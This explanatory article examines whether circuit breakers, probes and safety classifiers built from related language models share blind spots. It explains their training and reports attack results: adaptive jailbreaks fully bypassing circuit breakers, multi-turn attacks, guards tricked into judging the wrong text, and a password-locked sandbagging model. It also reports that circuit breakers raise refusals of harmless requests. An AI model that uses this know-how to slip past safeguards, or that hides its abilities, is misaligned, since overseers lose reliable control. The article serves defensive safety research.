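# Shared blind spots between circuit breakers and safety classifiers built from related language models

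## Layered defenses and the language models they are made from

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep them from helping with serious harm, such as making chemical weapons. No single technique does this reliably, so developers combine several. Some defenses change or read the internal workings of the model that answers the user (the protected model). Others are separate models that label its inputs and outputs as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where every slice has holes but the stack works as long as the holes do not line up.

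Circuit breakers and safety classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, often the same one or a close relative. If they inherit the same way of recognising harm, they may also inherit the same gaps, and one input may get past both. Here, a shared blind spot is a class of inputs that both defenses miss because they rely on the same features, not merely because the inputs are hard to recognise as harmful.

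### The parts of a defended model

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can turn a base model into a chat model or a classifier depending on the examples. The lineage of such a system is the base model it descends from.

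For each token, the network computes a vector of numbers at every layer. These vectors, called activations, are its internal representations of the text. Harmful and harmless text tend to produce different activations, and the patterns that separate them are called harm features. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes such a separation in three safety classifiers, though its test set had only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones.

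Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests. It works much better on plain requests than on adversarial inputs, which are prompts designed to get harmful output past a defense. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard set of harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 12.4% of them without an attack and to 44.5% under one automated attack. They argued that refusal training leaves the network's harmful states intact and reachable once an attacker gets around the refusal.

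Circuit breaker training pushes a model's representations of harmful text away from their original values, so that harmful generation breaks down. It reduced a Llama model's share of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over ten test settings, nine of which were attacks.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's internal representations without changing them. Probes are appealing because they need little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, takes roughly 8 billion.

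A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that checks prompts or responses for unsafe content. According to its model card, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B generates text stating whether a prompt or response is safe and, if not, which of 14 hazard categories it falls under. The probability of the first generated token serves as a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block.

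### One harmful request, four layers

Suppose a user asks for a way to make a banned nerve agent and hides the request inside an adversarial input. The route below combines the two classifiers from Sharma and colleagues with the circuit breakers and companion probe proposed by Zou and colleagues.

The input classifier, the first layer, receives only the prompt and can block the request before the protected model writes anything. It has no information about how the model would respond, so a strange but innocent prompt and a working attack can look much alike. Sharma and colleagues also trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a coded way of communicating, because the answer to such a prompt may be unreadable to any later defense.

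If the prompt passes, it reaches the protected model, which may still decline because of its refusal training. If the model instead starts to produce a harmful answer, the circuit breakers activate. In one case that Zou and colleagues plot for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the representations of a harmful answer began to diverge sharply from the original model's at layer 10, before the model had generated any token of its own. The circuit breakers do not flag or log anything, and the user receives incoherent text or a refusal.

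The probe runs alongside the protected model and reads activations that the model computes anyway. It is the only detector on the route with access to the model's internal state, and that state is its only input. In the version that Zou and colleagues tested, a single flagged token halted generation and replaced the answer with a refusal message. They suggest that a probe could also detect when the circuit breakers have fired and replace the garbled text with an explanation. Circuit-breaker training changes the activations that a probe reads, so a probe fitted to the original model might need refitting. The published comparison tests the two defenses separately, as alternatives.

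The last layer is the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues built one that receives the answer token by token, estimates at each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the stream when the estimate crosses a threshold. It does not read the prompt, so an adversarial input can affect it only through the words that the protected model produces. This limits the attacker's influence, but it also means the classifier cannot decode an answer whose meaning depends on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which assesses the answer together with the prompt. Their red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) then found serious gaps at about half the earlier rate. However, the attacker's text now reaches the classifier that monitors the output.

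Each layer handles only what the earlier ones let through. The harmful answers that reach an output classifier behind circuit breakers are the ones the circuit breakers failed to stop, and they may be nothing like the harmful answers in the benchmark on which developers tested the classifier.

### Where each system comes from

In 2024, Gray Swan AI, a security company with which several of the circuit-breaker researchers were affiliated, released two protected models, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR* and *Mistral-7B-Instruct-RR*. Their model cards describe them only as a Llama-3 model and a Mistral-7B model with circuit breakers inserted, but Zou and colleagues identify the exact models they were built from. Meta develops the Llama models, and Mistral is a French developer of open models.

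Among the classifiers, Llama Guard 3 is built from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, a later release than the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* also belongs to the Llama family, but it starts from the finished chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuard from a Mistral base to label harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. IBM built Granite Guardian from its own Granite 3.0 models for use with any language model (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024).

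| System | Role | Made from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR | Protected model with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zou and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-RR | Protected model with circuit breakers | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | Zou and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Safety classifier | Llama-3.1-8B (pretrained) | Meta |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | Safety classifier | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NVIDIA |
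| WildGuard | Safety classifier | Mistral-7b-v0.3 | Rao and colleagues |
| Granite Guardian 2B and 8B | Safety classifier | Granite 3.0 | Padhi and colleagues |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | Safety classifier for Claude Sonnet 4 (experiments) and Sonnet 4.5 (production) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic's linear probe | Probe | Activations of Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5 | Cunningham and colleagues |

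The last two rows describe a production system that Anthropic ran in shadow deployment in December 2025, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but alongside the live safeguards. The probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the traffic, to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The architecture Cunningham and colleagues describe has no circuit breakers, so evidence from this system applies directly to probes and classifiers, but only by analogy to circuit breakers and classifiers.

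Besides weights, defenses can share teacher models, which are language models that developers use to write or label training examples. GPT-4 labeled much of the data for WildGuard. The answers in that data came from a pool of models that included Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, apparently the same two chat models that later received circuit breakers. Mistral's Mixtral models wrote many of the synthetic prompts for IBM's Granite Guardian, which loosely ties that guard to the Mistral side of the table.

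The training prompts also overlap. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Granite Guardian all draw on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with human preference labels that Anthropic published in 2022. Zou and colleagues included XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, in the data they used to preserve normal behaviour during circuit-breaker training. The developers of WildGuard and Granite Guardian both generated harmless examples from XSTest's ten categories. A gap in either collection could reappear in systems whose base models are unrelated.

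### Four degrees of relatedness

Relatedness depends on which two models are being compared. Granite Guardian, for example, is closely related to a Granite chat model but not to a Llama model. Pairs of defenses fall into four groups, ranked by how much of the network the two defenses share.

A probe on the protected model itself is the closest case, because only one network is involved, apart from the few weights the probe adds. A prompt that shifts the model's activations also shifts the probe's input in the same computation.

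A classifier built from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights) as a chat model is a second network that began as an exact copy. NVIDIA's guard began as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model share an earlier checkpoint, since both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and Meta recommends deploying the guard with Llama 3.1. In each pair, the two networks process the text separately, and their weights now differ because of fine-tuning.

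A classifier and a circuit-breaker model from the same family are less closely related, and the relationship is harder to determine. Llama Guard 3 and the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model are such a pair, as are WildGuard and the Mistral circuit-breaker model, which come from different versions of Mistral-7B. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 can be placed in this group only by name. A shared family name does not show how many weights or how much pretraining text two models have in common. If the developer is closed, the models could share a checkpoint, come from separate training runs, or be related in some way between the two.

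An unrelated classifier does not share a checkpoint, model family, or teacher with the model it protects. Granite Guardian is close to unrelated to the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model, although the two share prompt collections.

Shared blind spots do not necessarily shrink steadily along this scale. A classifier may inherit weaknesses from its base model, and Meta warns that the performance of Llama Guard 3 may be limited by Llama 3.1's training data. But fine-tuning can also change a model's internal representations. Hossain and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on 2,000 harmless instruction examples and compared its representations before and after. Their similarity was 0.83, on a measure where 1 means identical geometry. This change is modest and was measured on few prompts, but the training was short, and turning a base model into a classifier typically takes much longer training.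 The similarity that remains from a common origin therefore needs to be measured for each pair of models.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about shared blind spots bundles together three claims, and support for one is often taken as support for all.

One claim, about mechanism, is that both defenses use the same harm features. Testing it means looking inside the networks, because two classifiers can give the same labels for different reasons. A better test would also change a feature to see whether both defenses respond.

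Another claim is that a single input can defeat both defenses. One successful attack is enough to show this, but it is weak evidence that the defenses use the same features, because a long prompt has room for two unrelated tricks, one for each defense. Two defenses might also use the same features but set different thresholds, so that an input weak enough to get past the laxer one still triggers the stricter one.

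The statistical claim is that the defenses miss the same inputs more often than the difficulty of those inputs explains. This matters most to anyone deciding whether a second layer is worth adding. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten would both miss one in a hundred if their misses were independent, and one in ten if their misses always coincided. Real pairs fall somewhere between, but part of any excess over one in a hundred comes from attacks that would fool almost any detector.

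Results from Rao and colleagues show how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. They added WildGuard as a filter to Tulu 2, a chat model descended from Meta's Llama 2, and sent it 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts. The filter cut the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 97%. With a safety-trained version of Tulu 2, the same filter cut the rate from 2.3% to 0.7%, a reduction of only about 70%.

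This pattern could come from a shared blind spot, or from the remaining 46 prompts being harder than the rest. If there is a shared blind spot, common lineage is an unlikely cause, since WildGuard descends from Mistral and Tulu 2 from Llama. Common training data is more likely, because the safety training and WildGuard both used adversarial prompts generated by the same method. With only 46 prompts before filtering and 14 after, a few mistakes by GPT-4, which graded the answers, could also change the percentage noticeably.

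## How circuit breakers and safety classifiers learn to recognise harm

Circuit-breaker training and classifier training both start with a pretrained network, some harmful text and some harmless text. A classifier learns to predict the label that someone has attached to each example, whereas circuit-breaker training changes the model's internal representations without training it to predict a label.

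### Representation rerouting, step by step

Zou and colleagues call their method representation rerouting. It uses two copies of the original chat model. One keeps its original weights throughout training. The other has low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. Only the adapters are trained, so they account for every difference between the finished model and the original. In both the Llama and the Mistral version, the adapters are in the linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20, and the later layers are unchanged.

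The training text consists of a harmful set and a retain set. For the harmful set, an uncensored language model wrote short harmful requests and answers across a wide range of categories. Zou and colleagues then removed samples that closely resembled HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests they planned to test on. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before: ordinary conversations from UltraChat, the harmless XSTest questions and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals.

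The researchers wanted the harmful set to produce the internal states behind a harmful answer, but a model trained to refuse can produce those behind a refusal instead. They therefore included harmful answers without the requests that had prompted them.

At each training step, both models process the same harmful examples, and the program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Let h be the original model's vector for a piece of text and h′ the copy's vector. The rerouting loss, a number that training tries to make small, is

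Lₛ = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns any negative value into zero, so training stops pushing the vectors apart once they reach a right angle.

Real vectors in these models have 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the original model's vector is h = (3, 4), which has length 5.

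| Copy's vector h′ | h · h′ | Cosine | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 15 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −4) | −7 | −0.28 | 0 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the copy still matches the original, and the third shows the result of successful training. The last row shows that the vectors' length does not affect the loss. Zou and colleagues nevertheless found that the vectors often became much longer once the circuit breakers activated.

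The loss also doesn't specify the new direction, so training can settle on any of the countless directions at right angles to h in the 4,096-dimensional space. The unchanged later layers then receive vectors unlike those they normally process, which is probably why harmful answers become incoherent. Zou and colleagues mention that one could instead steer the vectors toward a refusal or the end-of-text token, but they left this for future work.

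On the retain set, the loss is the straight-line distance between the two vectors:

Lᵣ = ‖h − h′‖₂.

The retain loss is stricter than the cosine. If the copy moved from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine would still be 1, but the retain loss would be 5.

A schedule weights the two losses:

L = cₛLₛ + cᵣLᵣ, with cₛ = α(1 − t/2T) and cᵣ = αt/2T.

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant, set to 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral. Over the 150 steps of the Llama 3 run, the weights start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5. Early training mostly disrupts harmful representations, and later training gives more weight to preserving the rest. The run took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

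### What sets off the circuit breakers

None of these formulas contains a definition of harm. The adapters learn only from which set an example belongs to and how the original model represents it. Their effect on new text therefore depends on how the original model represents that text. If the representation resembles those of the harmful examples, the change that the adapters learned should carry over. If it resembles those of ordinary conversation, the circuit breakers may never activate, because the retain loss has trained the adapters to leave such vectors unchanged.

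Adding more examples to the harmful set helps only up to a point. The original model may give almost the same vector to a harmful text and a harmless one. The rerouting loss then pushes the harmful text's vector towards 90 degrees from its original direction, while the retain loss penalises any movement of the harmless text's vector. Because the adapters start at layer 0, they could amplify a small early difference between the texts. If there is little difference to amplify, the model loses either some robustness or some of its normal behaviour.

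Zou and colleagues tested how far the protection spreads by splitting the harmful data into six categories and training a separate model on each. The Llama models resisted attacks best in the category they had trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against the others better than training on a narrow one like cybercrime. Protection carried over between categories better in the Mistral models, so some base models depend more than others on their training examples, even when trained the same way.

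The activations also show the dependence in individual cases. When the researchers began Mistral's response with the opening words of a harmful answer, the circuit breakers activated before the model generated anything. When the same opening was lightly disguised, the circuit breakers still worked, but they activated only after generation had begun.

Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and multi-turn conversations proved a harder test. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran an automated multi-turn attack against the released Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, making 20 attempts at each of ten harmful objectives. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original model. With circuit breakers, the success rate fell from 55.6%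 to 7.1% on one objective but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another, though the figures for single objectives are rough because each had so few attempts. Language models scored the attempts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the scores did not always match the paper's definition of success.

To look for a cause, the researchers trained small neural networks as probes on 2,400 examples from each of the two circuit-breaker training sets. The probes distinguished harmful tokens from harmless ones with 99.7% accuracy in the original model and 99.9% in the circuit-breaker model. These accuracies are probably too high because the data was split randomly by token, so tokens from one answer could appear in both the training and test sets.

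They then applied the probes to the final harmful answers from five successful attack conversations. In both models, the probes tended to mark fewer of an answer's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation preceded it. With the full conversation included, the model's representations of the tokens were closer to those of the harmless examples than to those of the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request and left the answer unchanged, the share of tokens marked as harmful rose significantly.

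The pattern appears in both networks, as one would expect if the circuit breakers had inherited a gap from the original model. This doesn't prove that they did, because five conversations from one kind of attack are a small sample, and one of the five partly broke the pattern. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that their probes may track some difference other than harmfulness. The harmful set consists of short synthetic exchanges, so a probe could score well by recognising their style, and a long conversation would differ from them in style as well as in apparent harm.

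### The 2024 results and later tests

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on two models from 2024, against attacks they chose that year. With circuit breakers, the Mistral model's average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% over the same ten settings as for Llama. A Mistral model that other researchers trained directly against one automated attack averaged 31.7%. Circuit breakers barely changed scores on general benchmarks, but they made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 real user requests, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

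Zou and colleagues also tested whether reading the representations would work as well as changing them. They trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe on the same harmful and retain sets. They set the thresholds so that the probes interrupted harmless conversations about as often as the circuit-breaker models did. The table gives average attack success rates over five settings, one of which had no attack.

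| Defense | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, if any | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With nonlinear probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The linear probe alone achieved 89% of the circuit breakers' reduction for Mistral and 80% for Llama. The nonlinear probe did better than circuit breakers in two of the five Mistral settings. Most of the information the circuit breakers needed was apparently already readable in the original model's activations. However, the comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the attackers did not know about them and so did not optimise against them.

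The choice of training data mattered too. When the harmful set included text that gets past the refusal mechanism, the Llama model's average success rate over six attacks fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model worse at ordinary conversation. The researchers also tried pushing harmful representations toward random directions instead of away from their original values. On Llama, one version of this lowered the attack success rate only to 9.7%, and two others failed to train.

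Circuit breakers did far worse in later evaluations that adapted attacks to the defense. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% attack success on both released models, using a level of access they call unrealistic for closed models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 defenses, including circuit breakers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

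Such attacks remain possible partly because rerouting does not remove what the model knows. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a test model that performs well only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers added rerouting on prompts without the password. A method that had recovered 99% of the hidden performance from the version without rerouting now recovered none, and further fine-tuning recovered little. With the password, though, the model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its ceiling, so the ability was still there. The hidden ability was answering multiple-choice questions, so the result applies to harmful knowledge only by analogy.

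### From language model to safety classifier

A base model can continue a text that describes a crime without stating whether the text is harmful. To make a classifier, developers frame that judgment as text for the model to continue. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta did this with Llama 2 7B to build the first Llama Guard model.

The input has four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chat model's, a policy, the conversation, and the required answer format. The policy lists numbered categories of harm and describes plainly what each one forbids and allows. Like Llama Guard 3, the model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. This is ordinary text generation, so the network needs no new parts. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights until the right word becomes the most probable continuation.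 Inan and colleagues mention no adapters, so they presumably updated the whole network. They trained it for only 500 steps at a low learning rate, or about one pass through the data.

To build Llama Guard's training data, Meta's researchers took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness, and discarded the original answers. One of Meta's internal Llama models wrote new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red-teamers then labeled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labeled prompts and responses, three quarters of which were used for training. Llama Guard therefore learned to assess chat models' answers from examples written by a related Llama model.

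The categories vary widely in size, from 3,915 prompts for criminal planning to 89 for suicide and self-harm. Yet the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.842 for self-harm and 0.692 for sexual content, which had three times as many examples. The self-harm score is imprecise because the test portion must have held only about 22 of those prompts. Still, it suggests that the classifier was relying on distinctions the network had learned in pretraining, and that a few dozen examples were enough to teach it how to label them.

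Inan and colleagues also wanted the classifier's verdict to depend on the written policy. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". In others, they deleted categories that did not apply, and they shuffled the category numbers throughout. The same text could therefore be unsafe under one policy and safe under another. Circuit-breaker training has no counterpart to this method.

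It is unclear how much the policy text contributes. On a test set from OpenAI, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the second score to 0.872. These differences are small, perhaps because the two policies overlap, or because the classifier's weights already contain a general idea of harm that the policy text only adjusts.

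Another experiment supports the second explanation. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, a collection of user conversations labelled for toxicity, to match a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Llama Guard's earlier training under one policy helped it learn another. The plain model could also learn the task, but it produced only malformed answers before fine-tuning.

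As with Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard's knowledge is limited by its pretraining data, which are mostly in English. Inan and colleagues also note that Llama Guard is still a language model, so it may follow instructions hidden in the text it is assessing. A circuit-breaker model is exposed to hostile instructions too, but it does not issue a verdict that they could change directly.

### Training data written from a constitution

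Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers depend much less on human labels. Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that describes permitted and restricted content. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of the properties of household chemicals but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Describing permitted content matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block all chemistry.

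A language model without harmlessness training writes requests that span the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the instructions around them and applying known attack techniques. A separate automated process generates new attacks. Finally, they add harmless text so that the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like.

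The input classifier learns much as Llama Guard does, by predicting the next token after a template that contains the user's text. The output classifier has to give a score while the answer is still appearing, so it gets a new part: a linear layer, called a value head, that turns the network's activations at each token into a probability. Its training loss for an answer of T tokens is

L = λ · L(next token) + Σₖ BCE(y, p(harmful | t₁…tₖ)), for k = 1 to T.

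Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The sum runs over every opening portion of the answer, so the classifier has to predict from the first words whether the complete answer will be harmful.

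The first term is the pretraining loss, weighted by a constant λ. Sharma and colleagues include it to regularise the classifier, or keep it from fitting the training examples too closely. The term also trains the network to remain a good language model, so it may keep the classifier's features closer to those of its base model than training on the labels alone would. Sharma and colleagues do not report a test of this.

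At the start of training, the probability p is the value head's score at the current token. Over the first three quarters of training, it gradually becomes the running maximum, the highest score so far. If three tokens score 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the running maximum is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The running maximum matches how the system works in use, where it cannot take back a decision to stop an answer. It also means that one false alarm in a harmless answer adds to the loss at every later token, which teaches the classifier to give a high score only when the text so far justifies it.

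For the first version, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers would guard. That version was impractically strict and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the next one, they fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard an updated Sonnet, recalibrated the thresholds and wrote a fuller description of permitted content. The new version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the model without classifiers. Because so many things changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the two versions whether building the classifiers from the model they guarded affected robustness.

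Two scaling experiments help separate the effects of a classifier's base model from those of its training examples. When the training data stayed the same, classifiers built from larger models were more robust, and the input classifiers among them lost less accuracy on kinds of attack that the training had not covered. Using more examples and more kinds of transformation with the same base model also generally helped. A classifier's weakness could therefore come from either its base model or its training examples.

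### How far the verdict rests on the geometry

If a classifier's judgment depends on a separation between harmful and harmless text in its activations, damaging that separation should make the judgment worse. Hossain and colleagues tested something close to this in May 2026 by giving Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian the same short fine-tuning on harmless examples. They trained each guard with low-rank adapters for three passes through the examples, and compared the activations at the last token of each test prompt before and after training.

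Their main measure of separation, the Fisher score, divides the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless vector by the spread within the two groups:

Fisher score = ‖μₕ − μᵦ‖ / (σₕ + σᵦ).

Here μₕ and μᵦ are the averages for harmful and harmless (benign) prompts, and σₕ and σᵦ are the spreads around them. They also counted how often each guard's output for 20 harmful prompts contained refusal words.

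| Guard | Fisher score | Distance between averages | Outputs with refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 | 85% → 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 5% → 15% |
| WildGuard | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 | 35% → 5% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the geometry predicts safety behaviour, and that guards that represent harm along only a few directions are the most fragile. The Granite result fits this reading best, but its exact zeros are suspicious. A distance of 0.00 means that the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt produced the same vector. Gradual erosion would rarely produce this, but a numerical failure during training easily could. If the model broke in that way, its geometry and behaviour would collapse together whether or not one normally predicts the other.

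Harmless fine-tuning reduced Llama Guard 3's separation by about a quarter, yet its refusal count went up. That count is a poor test of a model whose job is to generate "safe" or "unsafe". Even before the fine-tuning, the researchers could not classify 90% of its outputs as either refusing or complying. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the fine-tuning affected Llama Guard's verdicts.

In WildGuard, the most informative case, the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts fell by 28%, but the spread within each group fell by about as much, so the Fisher score hardly changed. Refusals still dropped, and the attack success rate on four benchmarks, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. A network can evidently keep harmful and harmless prompts apart in its last layer and still give worse answers, because the step from activations to output has changed.

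Hossain and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty meant to preserve the geometry, which discouraged moving the activations of the test prompts along the directions that separate harmful from harmless. Granite Guardian then kept a refusal rate of 75%, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning. This is better evidence of a causal role than the correlations are, because the researchers intervened on the representations and the classifiers' behaviour changed. But the penalty also introduced harmful prompts into training that otherwise had none, which could have helped in other ways. A classifier's verdict seems to depend partly on the separation and partly on how the rest of the network uses it.

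### What the two defenses share

The table compares the designs. Its last column describes the first generation of Anthropic's output classifier, which did not take the prompt as input.

| | Circuit breakers | Llama Guard | Constitutional output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Move harmful representations away from the original model's and keep the others | Generate the correct label | Predict at every token whether the full answer is harmful |
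| Source of the definition of harm | The choice of examples | A written policy and human labels | A constitution, by way of synthetic examples |
| Text available in use | The conversation and the answer so far | The policy and the conversation | The answer so far |
| Output | Incoherent text or a refusal | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories | A probability of harm |

Circuit breakers and safety classifiers both start with features learned in pretraining, and the evidence suggests they rely heavily on them. A linear probe on an unmodified chat model achieved most of the benefit of circuit breakers, and Llama Guard did well on a category with fewer than a hundred examples. If related base models share a weakness in those features, neither form of training is certain to fix it.

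Training examples may also link the defenses. Sharma and colleagues note that labeled data from a constitution can train probes as well as classifiers, so a developer could easily build an internal and an external defense on the same examples. Even without shared examples, all three designs learned from harmful answers written by language models. Forms of harm that such models seldom produce are likely to be scarce in every one of these training sets, regardless of which model each defense was built from.

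The training objectives allow the defenses to diverge. Training on labels can sharpen a distinction that is faint in a classifier's base model, and the policy or constitution can include kinds of harm that the base model never separated clearly. Circuit breakers have less room to change, because the retain loss keeps their representations of harmless text close to the original model's. The defenses also receive different text. The multi-turn conversations seem to work by changing how a chat model represents its own answer in context, and a classifier that reads only the answer would not be affected in the same way. Neither kind of training specifies which features the network must use, so two systems that start from identical weights can meet their objectives using different ones.

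## Whether the two defenses rely on the same harm features

Circuit breakers and a safety classifier can miss the same harmful input for unrelated reasons. Whether the misses share a cause depends on which part of each system failed.

### Where a defense can fail

In a detection failure, a network's activations do not distinguish a harmful input from a harmless one. In a decision failure, the activations distinguish the two, but the chat model answers the harmful input anyway or the classifier outputs "safe". A classifier can also fail through misdirection, where it classifies the wrong part of the text.

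Detection failures give the clearest reason to expect a shared blind spot. If the base model barely separates a disguised request from a harmless one, a circuit-breaker model and a classifier built from it both start with that weakness. Training may correct it in either of them, so a joint failure is likely but not certain. This reasoning applies only if both defenses assess the same text. Circuit breakers can activate on a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless, in which case only the input classifier fails.

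*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless prompts became significantly harder to separate in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the prompts were disguised. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is one of the two models that Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to.

Decision failures give no reason to expect both defenses to miss the same attack. When an attack suppresses refusal but leaves the representation of harm intact, circuit breakers should still activate, because they respond to that representation and not to the refusal. The classifier should also be unaffected, because its verdict depends on a mapping from features to labels that it learned in its own fine-tuning. That mapping can fail, but the circuit-breaker model does not contain it. A classifier fine-tuned from a finished chat model, such as NVIDIA's guard, may be an exception, because it could have reused the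 chat model's refusal mechanism for its verdicts. An attack on refusal might then fool the classifier, though the circuit breakers should still work.

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) showed that an attacker can lead guard models from several developers to judge harmless text instead of the harmful request. The attack does not require a weakness in the guards' harm features. Circuit breakers are not assigned a passage to judge, so there is no obvious reason for them to fail on the same input.

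### Harmfulness and refusal inside chat models

The distinction between detection and decision failures only makes sense if a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. A chat model's input format adds a few marker tokens after the user's request. Activations at the last token of the request mostly grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, while activations at the last marker token grouped them by whether the model would refuse. Removing the markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, with smaller drops for the other two models.

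The researchers then computed two directions. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the corresponding difference between refused and accepted requests, taken at the last marker. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, new requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and accepted ones had −0.14.

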